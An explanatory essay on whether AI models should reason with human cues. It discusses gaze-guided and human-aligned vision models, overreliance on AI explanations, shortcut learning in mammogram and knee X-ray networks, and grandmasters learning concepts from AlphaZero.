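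Wu and colleagues used gaze differently, as an extra input to a model that outlined tumours on whole-body PET/CT scans. They recorded the gaze of specialists and trainees as they read the scans. They scored the model's outlines with the Dice measure, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.60 without gaze and 0.68 with it. The share of the model's reported tumours that were real rose from 51% to 67%, and the share of real tumours that it found rose from 77% to 86%.

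Wu and colleagues warn that the "correct" outlines came from the same kind of readers as the gaze, so both may contain the same human mistakes. If a reader overlooks a tumour, it appears in neither the gaze data nor the outlines, and a model that also misses it isn't penalised. The gaze also helped to create the outlines that the researchers used to test its value, because when a reader pressed a key to select a tumour, the software proposed the bright spot nearest to the reader's last gaze point. Since this model takes gaze as an input, a hospital could use it only on scans that somebody had already read with an eye-tracker running.

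Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, trained a larger model called GazeX on the gaze of five radiologists. It writes reports on chest X-rays, answers questions about them and marks where a finding is. It answered 65% of the questions correctly, more than several well-known medical models, and marked findings about as well as systems trained on hand-drawn boxes. But the other systems also differ from GazeX in design and training data, so these results can't isolate the effect of gaze. The smaller studies are informative because they compare results with and without gaze.

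Lee and colleagues also checked whether radiologists look at X-rays in similar ways, since a model can learn a shared habit only if there is one. Five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays, and their gaze followed similar patterns. They looked longest at the middle of the image, which contains the lungs and heart. A model could learn to focus there from basic anatomy alone, so this agreement is weak evidence of how radiologists recognise disease.

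### Matching the parts of an image that people mark

Developers can also ask people to mark the parts of an image that matter. In an online game called ClickMe, players reveal an object to a computer partner piece by piece, choosing the parts they think will help it recognise the object. The game produced maps of these choices for nearly 200,000 photographs. People tend to mark an animal's face or the blade of a shovel.

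These marks are closer to stated cues than to used cues, because players mark what they believe is important. But researchers have checked them against people's performance. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the marked parts help people recognise objects more than merely eye-catching parts do.

Thomas Serre's group at Brown University has used the maps to test whether better image models use more of the cues that humans use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared the maps with the cues used by 84 networks. The group identified each network's cues by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change its answer. This is a better guide to the cues a network uses than an attention map, because a network can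 attend to a patch that doesn't affect its answer.

The network most like people reached only 38% of the level at which people agreed with one another. Among networks more accurate than that one, similarity to people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, right on 86% of the photographs, scored 22%, the same as a network right on only 63%. Even a single average map, used for every photograph, matched people's marks better than half of the networks did.

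Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern in a later comparison of hundreds of networks, of which 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. As accuracy approached the human level, networks also became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted this activity no better than a network from 2019. The more accurate networks relied more on features such as background textures and labels in the picture. Such strategies can be shortcuts, and Linsley and colleagues call them often inscrutable, but think they may be very useful for medical images.

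The newer networks differ from the older ones in size, design and training data as well as in their cues, so comparing them can't show how the cues alone affect accuracy. Fel and colleagues tested this by training four networks with a penalty for differences between a network's sensitivity to each pixel and the marks that people had made. All four became more accurate and more human-like than the same networks trained without the penalty. So using human cues need not reduce accuracy, at least for those four. The most accurate network in the study was not among them, and it is harder to say whether a network that already outperforms people would benefit.

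### Matching what people find similar

A model can also resemble people in which things it treats as similar. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and pictures with similar lists count as similar for the model. Researchers compare these similarities with people's answers to questions such as whether a dog is more like a fox or a fish.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how such similarity should affect learning from a few examples. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object only by comparisons ("it is more like the fox than the fish"). Suppose that a proportion ε of these comparisons are the wrong way round from the student's point of view. The useful information in each one, in bits, is then

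C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If the student always agrees with the teacher, C is 1. If the student disagrees 10% of the time, C falls to 0.53, and at 30% it is only 0.12. At 50% it is zero, because the student learns nothing from the teacher's comparisons. Above 50%, C rises again. A student who disagrees 90% of the time learns as much as one who disagrees 10% of the time, because they can reverse whatever the teacher says. The theory therefore predicts that very similar and very dissimilar students will learn well and that those in the middle will learn badly.

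Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 judgments by 1,200 people. As predicted, the models most similar to people were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and moderately similar models were worst. The models ranked in the same order when they had to recognise familiar objects in unusual pictures. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five models, based on one of the study's three measures of similarity.

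| Pictures | Most like people | Middle | Least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other versions of objects | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

I would be cautious about the right-hand column.

In the theory, a model very unlike people learns well when it reverses almost all human similarity comparisons. A model whose similarity judgments were unrelated to ours would reverse only half of them, and the theory predicts that it would do worst. The least human-like models may therefore do well for some other reason. All the models in the BEiT family had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples, which may have more to do with how their developers trained them.

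Similarity to people predicted only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example, and less when the task was recognising handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also point out that human representations may not help with problems people solve badly, such as predicting how a protein folds. For such problems, they would rather a model match the laws of physics than match people.

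Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a "teacher" model to people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used the teacher to pick the odd one out in a huge number of new triplets, and trained other existing models to agree with its choices. Before this training, one model represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, which share their colours and textures. Afterwards it grouped lizards with other animals.

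The models then did better on tasks unrelated to picking the odd one out. Given one example of each category, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and they gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that most models misclassify. Because the researchers compared each model with itself before and after the change, this is stronger evidence that similarity to humans helps than a comparison of 491 different models.

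The method also avoids most of the trouble with self-reports, because people could judge that the lizard belonged with the dog without having to explain why. But they were judging everyday objects, which almost everyone recognises correctly. An expert's sense of which scans look alike might be less reliable, and Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgment has flaws that a technical system may be better off without.

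### What people say they want

A model built around human cues may be worth building because it performs better, or because people prefer it. Keswani and colleagues tested people's preferences in an online survey of 150 people in the United States, excluding eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. For each of 16 tasks, respondents chose between the human-like AI, the unfamiliar one and the one that couldn't explain itself, on the understanding that all three were equally accurate.

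A statistically significant majority of respondents chose human-like reasoning for five of the tasks, including advising on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical treatment, deciding on bail and choosing military targets. Respondents leaned towards the AI with unfamiliar reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud, and towards the one that couldn't explain itself for scheduling meetings and predicting the weather.

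The descriptions may have favored the human-like AI. It was described as reasoning as "a thoughtful, informed person" would, while the other AI's reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". Some respondents may have chosen the human-like AI because it sounded thoughtful. Cognitive alignment also requires an AI to reason like the respondent, which wasn't part of the description.

Later questions asked about an AI that decides as the respondent would with enough time and information. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than a quarter of respondents called this essential and about another quarter called it very desirable. But when respondents rated how much various qualities affected their trust, this one's average rating rose the least between low-stakes and high-stakes uses. It rose by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.80 for clear explanations and 0.76 for correcting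 the respondent's own biases. Respondents seem to have wanted an AI that reasons as they would at their best, and above all one they could understand.

### What equal accuracy leaves out

The researchers told respondents that the AIs were equally accurate, which let them ask about reasoning alone. But respondents then didn't have to give up any accuracy to get human-like reasoning, so the survey doesn't show whether someone who prefers it for allocating kidneys would still prefer it if that AI were right 85% of the time and the alternative 90%. Outside a survey, people also have to judge an AI's accuracy for themselves, and they may take familiar reasoning as a sign of accuracy.

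Two AIs with the same average accuracy can also make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right about 90 of 100 scans, and so are two AIs. The first reasons like the doctor and gets the same ten scans wrong, so it never disagrees with the doctor or prompts a second look. The second AI's mistakes are independent of the doctor's. On average, it will disagree with the doctor about 18 scans, including nine that the doctor got wrong, and both will be wrong about only one. If the doctor can work out who is right after a disagreement, the second AI is much more useful, although the survey would describe the two as equally accurate.

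Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a different approach can catch errors that people miss, but they also cite evidence that combining people with AI doesn't always help. Whether the combination helps depends largely on how doctors respond when they disagree with the AI, and a familiar explanation could affect their response.

### Is the extra trust deserved?

Keswani and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Chanda and colleagues examined an AI that explains its diagnoses of melanoma, a skin cancer, the way dermatologists do. Dermatologists trusted the AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. This fits the idea that people trust reasoning like their own. But a dermatologist can't tell from the overlap whether the AI is right, because both may be making the same mistake.

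Trust is deserved if people follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An increase in trust, or even in accuracy, doesn't show that they do. In the table's invented example, an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 moles correctly, and doctors choose between two diagnoses for each mole, before and after the AI starts giving familiar explanations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that doctors follow (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
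| Wrong advice that doctors overrule (of 10) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 100) | 86 | 90 |

With the explanations, the doctors trust the AI more and make fewer mistakes. But they catch only two of its errors instead of six, and they do no better than the AI would alone. If the AI got worse, perhaps because the hospital bought a new camera, the doctors would be less likely to notice.

Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and explanations can increase it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) review several experiments in which people followed wrong advice more often when the AI showed how much each cue had contributed than when it gave only its answer. In their own study, 26 participants, most of whom knew a lot about AI, thought aloud while predicting people's incomes and classifying short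 biographies with an AI's help. Showing each cue's contribution again led to overreliance and did not improve decisions.

Showing examples worked better than listing cues. When the AI showed two similar past cases, with its own answer and the correct one for each, participants relied less on its mistakes and did better than either they or the AI did alone. People can see from a past mistake that the AI may be wrong again, which a list of sensible cues doesn't show them. However, the study was small, and Chen and colleagues cite another experiment in which examples worked less well than lists of cues.

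The participants' comments suggest how a familiar explanation could do harm. Chen and colleagues identified three reasons people overruled the AI: they already had a strong view of the answer, they knew of a weakness in the AI, or they saw it relying on a cue that made no sense to them. An AI trained to use human cues, or merely cite them, will give people that last reason less often, even when its answer is wrong.

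Part of the problem is that checking an explanation takes effort. Chen and colleagues describe research by Vasconcelos and others in which people weighed that effort against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. Buçinca and others reduced overreliance by making people slow down and think, but people liked those systems less. People may not make the best use of the AI they prefer, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on preference surveys.

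The experiments on overreliance mostly compared giving an explanation with giving none, or one format with another. A clinic could test more directly whether doctors should place extra trust in familiar reasoning. It could show its doctors an AI's answers to past cases, including some wrong ones, and give half of them explanations based on cues they recognise and the other half explanations based on cues they don't. If the doctors with familiar explanations accepted more of the wrong answers, their extra trust would be misplaced.

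## Medical imaging models that use cues experts do not

Researchers can test whether a network and a radiologist use different cues by removing one kind of information from an image and seeing whose diagnoses change. This requires no explanation from either. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) did this by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail but leaves the larger shapes.

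### Blurring mammograms

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and said for each breast whether it contained a malignant lesion. A computer blurred each exam by an amount picked at random from nine levels, the lowest of which was no blur. Each radiologist saw an exam only once, since someone who had seen the sharp version might remember it. Five networks judged every exam at every level, since they would not remember earlier versions.

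Because the radiologists saw different versions, their raw results were hard to compare. Makino and colleagues therefore fitted this formula to the answers:

P(reader reports cancer) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the model of kidney choices. The number b depends on the type of lesion, μ on how suspicious the particular breast looks, and ν on the reader's habits, such as a tendency to raise false alarms. Finally, γ is the effect of a given amount of blur on a given type of lesion.

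Some of the cancers showed up as microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium. Blurring the images made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting these, so the test couldn't show whether they used different cues. With soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. The networks were therefore using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. Combining the two types of lesion in one analysis would have hidden this difference.

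Seven radiologists also marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image from 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions hurt the networks about as much as blurring the whole image, so much of the detail the networks relied on was outside the marked regions.

None of this shows who was right. The fine detail might come from changes a tumour causes in the surrounding tissue, or from the X-ray machine. Its location doesn't settle this, because radiologists also seem to respond to the texture of the whole breast.

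Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images. These did about as well on soft tissue lesions as networks trained on sharp images, so radiologists probably lose little by ignoring the fine detail. But the exams included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, too few to rule out a small benefit from the detail. The images also came from a single hospital system, so the study can't show whether relying on the detail would cause errors at other hospitals.

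Even an approved product can rely on a cue that fails elsewhere. Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer program, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate melanoma with the marks surgeons draw on skin. When researchers tested it on outside images, its false alarm rate rose by 40%.

### Two predictions from the same knees

Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or their X-rays may show damage that the radiologists' grades leave out. Surgeons need to know which, because replacing the knee would not remove a cause outside it.

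In 2021, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tried to answer this by training a network to predict the pain patients reported. Earlier networks had mostly been trained to predict radiologists' grades. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed 4,796 people who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. On a 100-point scale, Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than other patients. The researchers then estimated this gap among patients with the same radiologist's grade, and among patients with the same network score. The table shows the results for 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

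| What the comparison holds constant | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

Doctors developed the 0-to-4 grade decades ago with white British patients, so it may well miss damage that is more common in other people. Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from inside the knee. They estimated that using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement from 11% to 22%.

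The score still predicts any one patient's pain poorly. It accounts for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

Three years later, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks of the same basic design as Pierson's on X-rays from the same study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Given one person who avoids beer and one who doesn't, their network would rank the pair correctly 73% of the time, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The figure for beans was 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the researchers don't think knees contain a "hidden truth" about beans or beer, but also say the result isn't "mere chance". The networks had found real patterns in the data, but these didn't reflect any effect of beans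 or beer on the knee.

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had drawn a conclusion much like Pierson's. Hill, Byrum and colleagues, in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained a network to predict pain from these X-rays and presented it as a way to separate causes of pain inside the knee from those outside it. By the same pairwise measure, it recognised extreme pain 78% of the time, not far above the 73% for beer. It also caught 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had given the lowest grade, but Hill and colleagues don't report how many painless knees with that grade it wrongly flagged. At a similar cut-off, it wrongly flagged 39% of all knees with little or no pain.

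We therefore can't tell from successful prediction whether the pain network found damage that radiologists miss. Both networks need the same further tests.

### Removing the suspected cue

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a suspected cue by removing it, as Makino and colleagues did with fine detail. For the predictions about beans and beer, the obvious cue to suspect is the clinic where the X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could identify the clinic from an Osteoarthritis Initiative X-ray with over 95% accuracy. Patients also differed from clinic to clinic. If fewer people eat refried beans in one city than in another, a network that recognises the clinic can predict better than chance who avoids them.

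Yet the predictions held up when the researchers removed differences between clinics and between makers of X-ray machines. Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from learning one such cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. The test can therefore show that a network doesn't need a certain cue, but its main weakness is that the network may have replaced that cue with another shortcut that nobody suspects.

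Pierson and colleagues covered small patches of each X-ray in turn and mapped which ones changed the predicted pain most. In the example they show, the important patches were around the knee joint and not, for instance, on a label at the edge of the picture. This is limited reassurance, because the beans network also came with maps of this general kind, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls spurious. A map shows where a cue is without identifying it. If one clinic's machine produces slightly sharper pictures, the joint will be sharper too, and a network could recognise the clinic from the joint alone.

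Researchers can also use software to draw a disease into a healthy chest X-ray, as *RoentMod* (2026) describes. When they added one disease, existing networks often raised their estimates for other diseases too. Such a network may be using signs of one disease to diagnose another because it has learned that the two tend to occur together. The test is less reliable if the software also changes something else in the image, which might happen without anybody noticing.

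For the knee network, the most useful version of this test would be to edit the new sign of damage out of an X-ray and see whether the predicted pain falls. Nobody can do this yet because Pierson and colleagues don't know what the sign is.

### Other hospitals and other machines

A cue that comes from one clinic's equipment should stop working at another clinic. To check whether their network relied on such cues, Pierson and colleagues retrained it on four of the study's five sites, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for every site. On average, the score then accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. The network's success therefore doesn't depend on training with X-rays from the clinic where it is tested, although the fall from 43% suggests that such training helps.

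All five sites belonged to one study and followed the same X-ray protocol, so ordinary hospitals would be a harder test. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025) trained a network on Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays to predict whose arthritis would get worse over four years. The network missed 8% of the knees that got worse among new patients from the same study, but 28% at Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. The higher miss rate doesn't prove that the network had learned a shortcut, because a valid cue can also be harder to see on different equipment or in different patients.

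For COVID-19 models, the problem was often the data. If a collection takes its COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital and its other X-rays from elsewhere, a network can appear very accurate by identifying where each X-ray came from. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 could rely on such confounding differences instead of signs of disease.

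Researchers can look for these differences before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each respond to one suspicious property, such as image sharpness, to test whether that property alone can separate COVID-19 patients from everybody else. Sharpness and contrast each could in a collection called COVIDx, but neither could in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts.

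Some misleading cues work at every hospital. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) mentions networks that detect a collapsed lung by the drain in the patient's chest. Doctors everywhere use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so such a network could pass tests at many hospitals. It would fail on the patients who need the diagnosis, because they don't have a drain yet.

Beer could be a similar case. If the network tells men from women by bone size, and men drink more beer, its predictions of beer drinking would hold up in other cities because bone size would be a dependable cue. We still couldn't learn from them how beer affects knees. The same difficulty applies to Pierson's claim, which is about where the pain comes from as well as whether a network can predict it.

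### New data on the old puzzle

Pierson and colleagues asked for tests in independent populations, and a dataset suitable for such tests now exists. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about half a million knee X-rays from 83,011 patients at four American hospitals. About 40% of the patients are Black. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black patients rated their knee pain 4.7 on average and white patients 3.6.

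So far, studies of these patients have neither confirmed nor refuted the new cue. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) trained several networks to predict pain from the X-rays. The predictions were off by about 2 points on average, but this is hard to interpret because they don't report the error from guessing the average score for every patient. They also didn't check whether the predictions accounted for the racial gap.

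Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, had a computer sort 20,030 of the patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. The table compares two of these groups.

| | Older patients with more visible damage | Patients with more pain than their X-rays suggest |
|---|---|---|
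| Average grade (0–4) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Typical pain (0–10) | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Share who are Black | 29% | 54% |
| Ever had a knee replaced | 85% | 55% |

Patients in the right-hand column tended to wait longer for a knee replacement than patients in the left-hand column, even after the researchers accounted for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The puzzle therefore isn't limited to the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The study doesn't solve it, because the researchers used only grades assigned by another network and did not check the X-rays for damage that the grades leave out, and pain from outside the knee would produce the same table.

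A more informative test would be to run Pierson's original network, without retraining, on the Emory X-rays. If its score again accounted for much more of the racial gap than the grade did, we could rule out most explanations that depend on how the first study took its X-rays.

### Controlling for confounders

A confounder is related to both the image and the outcome. Body weight, for example, shows up on an X-ray and also strains the knees. Researchers can compare patients who are similar on the confounder and see whether the network's predictions are still accurate.

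Pierson and colleagues did this thoroughly. When their network predicted 10 points more pain for one patient than for another, the first patient reported 9.4 points more on average. Among patients with the same clinic, age, sex, weight, history of injury, and smoking and drinking habits, the difference was 7.7 points. So those facts explain some of the network's success but not most of it. A network that predicted beer drinking from sex alone would fail this test, because it would make the same prediction for all patients of the same sex.

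The same method can expose a shortcut. In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues found that a network for detecting hip fractures did no better than guessing among patients who were alike in personal details and in how the hospital had taken their X-rays.

Pierson and colleagues also tested whether the knee network had found any new cues. When they held constant 19 features that radiologists already grade, including bone spurs and the width of the gap between the bones, the network's score predicted pain as well as before. But this check was incomplete, because radiologists had graded most of these features only in participants who developed arthritis, and the researchers assumed that everybody else had none. If the network detected a small bone spur in one of those other knees, a familiar cue would have looked new.

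Using race as a cue is a more serious problem. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can identify patients' self-described race from X-rays and other scans, although radiologists can't. Black patients in the knee study reported more pain, so a network could improve its predictions by identifying race and raising its pain estimates for Black patients.

Pierson and colleagues showed that their score still predicted pain when they held race, income and education constant, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately. So the network did more than recognise race. But it may also have recognised race, which would inflate the 43%.

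Suppose, with invented numbers, that real differences in damage account for 2 points of the gap, and that the network also adds 3 points of predicted pain to every knee it identifies as a Black patient's. Comparing patients with equal scores would shrink the gap by 5 points, although damage accounts for only 2 of them. The network would still pass the check, because the extra points are the same for everyone within a group and don't affect how well the score predicts which patients in that group have more pain.

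In another experiment in the same paper, which had a different purpose, the researchers trained a network only on patients who were not Black. The network could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, but its score still accounted for about 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on the same number of patients, including Black patients, accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade.

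Pierson and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a network needs varied patients to learn which damage causes pain. They may be right, but the same difference would appear if the other networks had partly learned to recognise race. Until someone separates these explanations, 20% is a safer estimate than 43% for the share of the gap that comes from damage visible on an X-ray. It could be too low, because a network that never saw Black patients may have missed kinds of damage more common among them. It could also be too high if the network picked up on weight or something else outside the joint.

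*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) suggests a way to separate them. It measures how much information a network carries about an attribute such as age or race, and whether networks that carry more of it also treat groups more unequally. For knees, a researcher could train many versions of the network that carry different amounts of information about race. If the versions that carry almost none account for as much of the gap as the others, the 43% is probably sound.

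Researchers can control only for confounders that somebody recorded, and nobody recorded how stressful the patients' lives were. They can also control for too much. If a damaged knee keeps a person from exercising and they gain weight, comparing only people of equal weight hides some of the effect of the damage.

### Outcomes that experts did not label

Pierson's network could find something that radiologists miss because it learned from patients' own reports. But patients also reported whether they avoided beans, so using this kind of label does not show that a network has discovered anything.

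Among patients who started with the same amount of pain, those with higher scores from the pain network were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, with odds 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation in the score. Their X-ray grades also got worse faster. Stress could explain the later pain, but it is a less natural explanation for bones that look worse on the next X-ray. This is some of the best evidence that the network detects something in the knee, although the effect on grades was small, at 0.07 standard deviations.

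Nobody could run a comparable test on the beans network, because avoiding beans doesn't predict any particular change in a knee. This is a reason to take the pain network more seriously, though both networks could have learned shortcuts from the same images.

When experts can't predict an outcome, their agreement with a network doesn't show whether it has found a real cue. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* (2021), two radiologists tried to predict from MRI scans whose knee arthritis would get worse within a year. They scored 58% and 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and said most of their decisions were practically random. A network that did much better would have to be using something they didn't, and following the patients for a year would show whether its predictions were right.

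Researchers need to choose carefully which outcome a network predicts. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* (2026) follows patients who have one knee replaced, to see whether an X-ray of the other knee can predict its replacement within five years. Operations are easy to count, but they happen only if a surgeon recommends them, and surgeons are more likely to operate on knees with high grades. A network could therefore learn to detect the features that lead surgeons to operate instead of those that cause pain. Its predictions of surgery would still be correct, so finding this fault would take other tests.

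### Can experts learn the cue?

If people can learn to see a cue, they can use what they know about the body to judge whether it makes sense. Raat and colleagues' training experiment with mammograms showed that a cue doesn't need a name before people can learn to see it.

In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues tried to put into words the cues that networks use. Much as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with mug shots, they used generative AI to alter photographs of skin until a network changed its diagnosis, then asked dermatologists what was different. Some changes would matter to a dermatologist, such as darker pigment in a mole, but others were irrelevant to the disease, such as the colour balance of the photograph.

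The same method might work on knees. A program could alter an X-ray so that the network predicts more pain, and radiologists could describe the change. If they saw a thinner layer of bone under the cartilage, they could look for this in other patients and check it with other kinds of scan. They would suspect that the network was responding to the X-ray machine if the picture was just slightly brighter. For the beans network, we expect they would see differences in brightness or bone size, or nothing they could describe.

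Experts can also learn a bad cue and may then invent a medical reason for it. For example, surgeons' marks on the skin are easy to see, and a student who learned only from photographs might well start using them. Experts' failure to learn a network's cue is also hard to interpret, because a faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels could be a real sign of disease that people cannot see. Even if experts describe a cue plausibly, researchers would still have to edit the image to test whether the network uses it.

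### Trying it on patients

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but doctors often have to wait for patients' outcomes to check a medical judgment. A prospective trial, in which researchers decide what to measure before the results exist, could test the pain network's score. Researchers could give the score to a randomly chosen half of a group of surgeons, let the other half work as usual, and ask all the patients about their pain a year or two later.

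Pierson and colleagues had no such trial. They worked out who might qualify for surgery under their score, and accept that this part of their work is speculative. The score would benefit patients only if surgeons acted on it sensibly and replacing these knees relieved the pain. If much of the pain comes from outside the knee, some patients would go through a major operation for little relief, and a trial would show this. Nobody would propose a trial of the beans network, because no treatment depends on its answer.

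Even a successful trial would not show that the network's score measures damage. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients had about 22% lower odds of having knee surgery than other patients. If the network partly detects race, using it would direct more operations to people who had been getting too few, and they might benefit a great deal. Surgeons would then have good reason to keep using the score, but it could be unreliable in a country where different groups go without treatment.

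A trial also measures average results at the participating hospitals, with the machines they had at the time. It could miss harm to a small group of patients, or a fault that appears only when a hospital buys new equipment. Hospitals would have to keep comparing the network's predictions with their patients' outcomes after the trial ended.

In the meantime, Pierson and colleagues suggest using the network to assist doctors, not replace them. When a patient is in severe pain but has a low grade, a high score from the network could prompt the surgeon to examine the knee again or order an MRI. That would be useful if the network has found real damage and would do limited harm if it hasn't. Using the score to decide who gets an operation would need much stronger evidence.

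## Systems that outperform experts in games and mathematics

A chess game produces a result within hours, whereas a hospital may wait years to learn whether an unfamiliar cue helps its patients. Chess programs have been beating the best players for decades, so when one plays a move that no expert would consider, the experts' surprise is weak evidence against the move. But the program's record doesn't prove the move right, because a program can win nearly every game and still repeat certain mistakes.

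### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

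AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, and a search explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered. They then looked for a short list of weights, v, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the network's numbers for a position in the preferred continuation, z⁻ is its numbers for the matching position in an inferior one, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred continuation gives (2, 5, 1) and then (1, 6, 3), while the inferior one gives (3, 1, 1) and then (2, 2, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy the rule, since 5 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 2. Whatever the second number measures may be what makes the preferred plan better.

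This produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or mattered in only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

- They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, so that the ideas would be ones it had learned late.
- They trained an earlier, weaker version on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on new ones. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
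- They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The last test shows that a concept is unusual in the AlphaZero network's representations of human games. A grandmaster might know the idea but rarely get to use it.

It is also unclear whether AlphaZero uses the new concepts, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers strengthened some concepts inside the network and found that it solved more puzzles about them, but people had already labelled those concepts.

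The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table doesn't name the players because their scores are anonymous in the paper.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
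|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally considered a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

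### What four participants can establish

The four grandmasters each solved between one and five more puzzles. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Four people can be enough to show that something is possible, and few people would ask for a larger sample if one grandmaster had gone from 0 of 50 to 45 of 50, but the gains here were much smaller.

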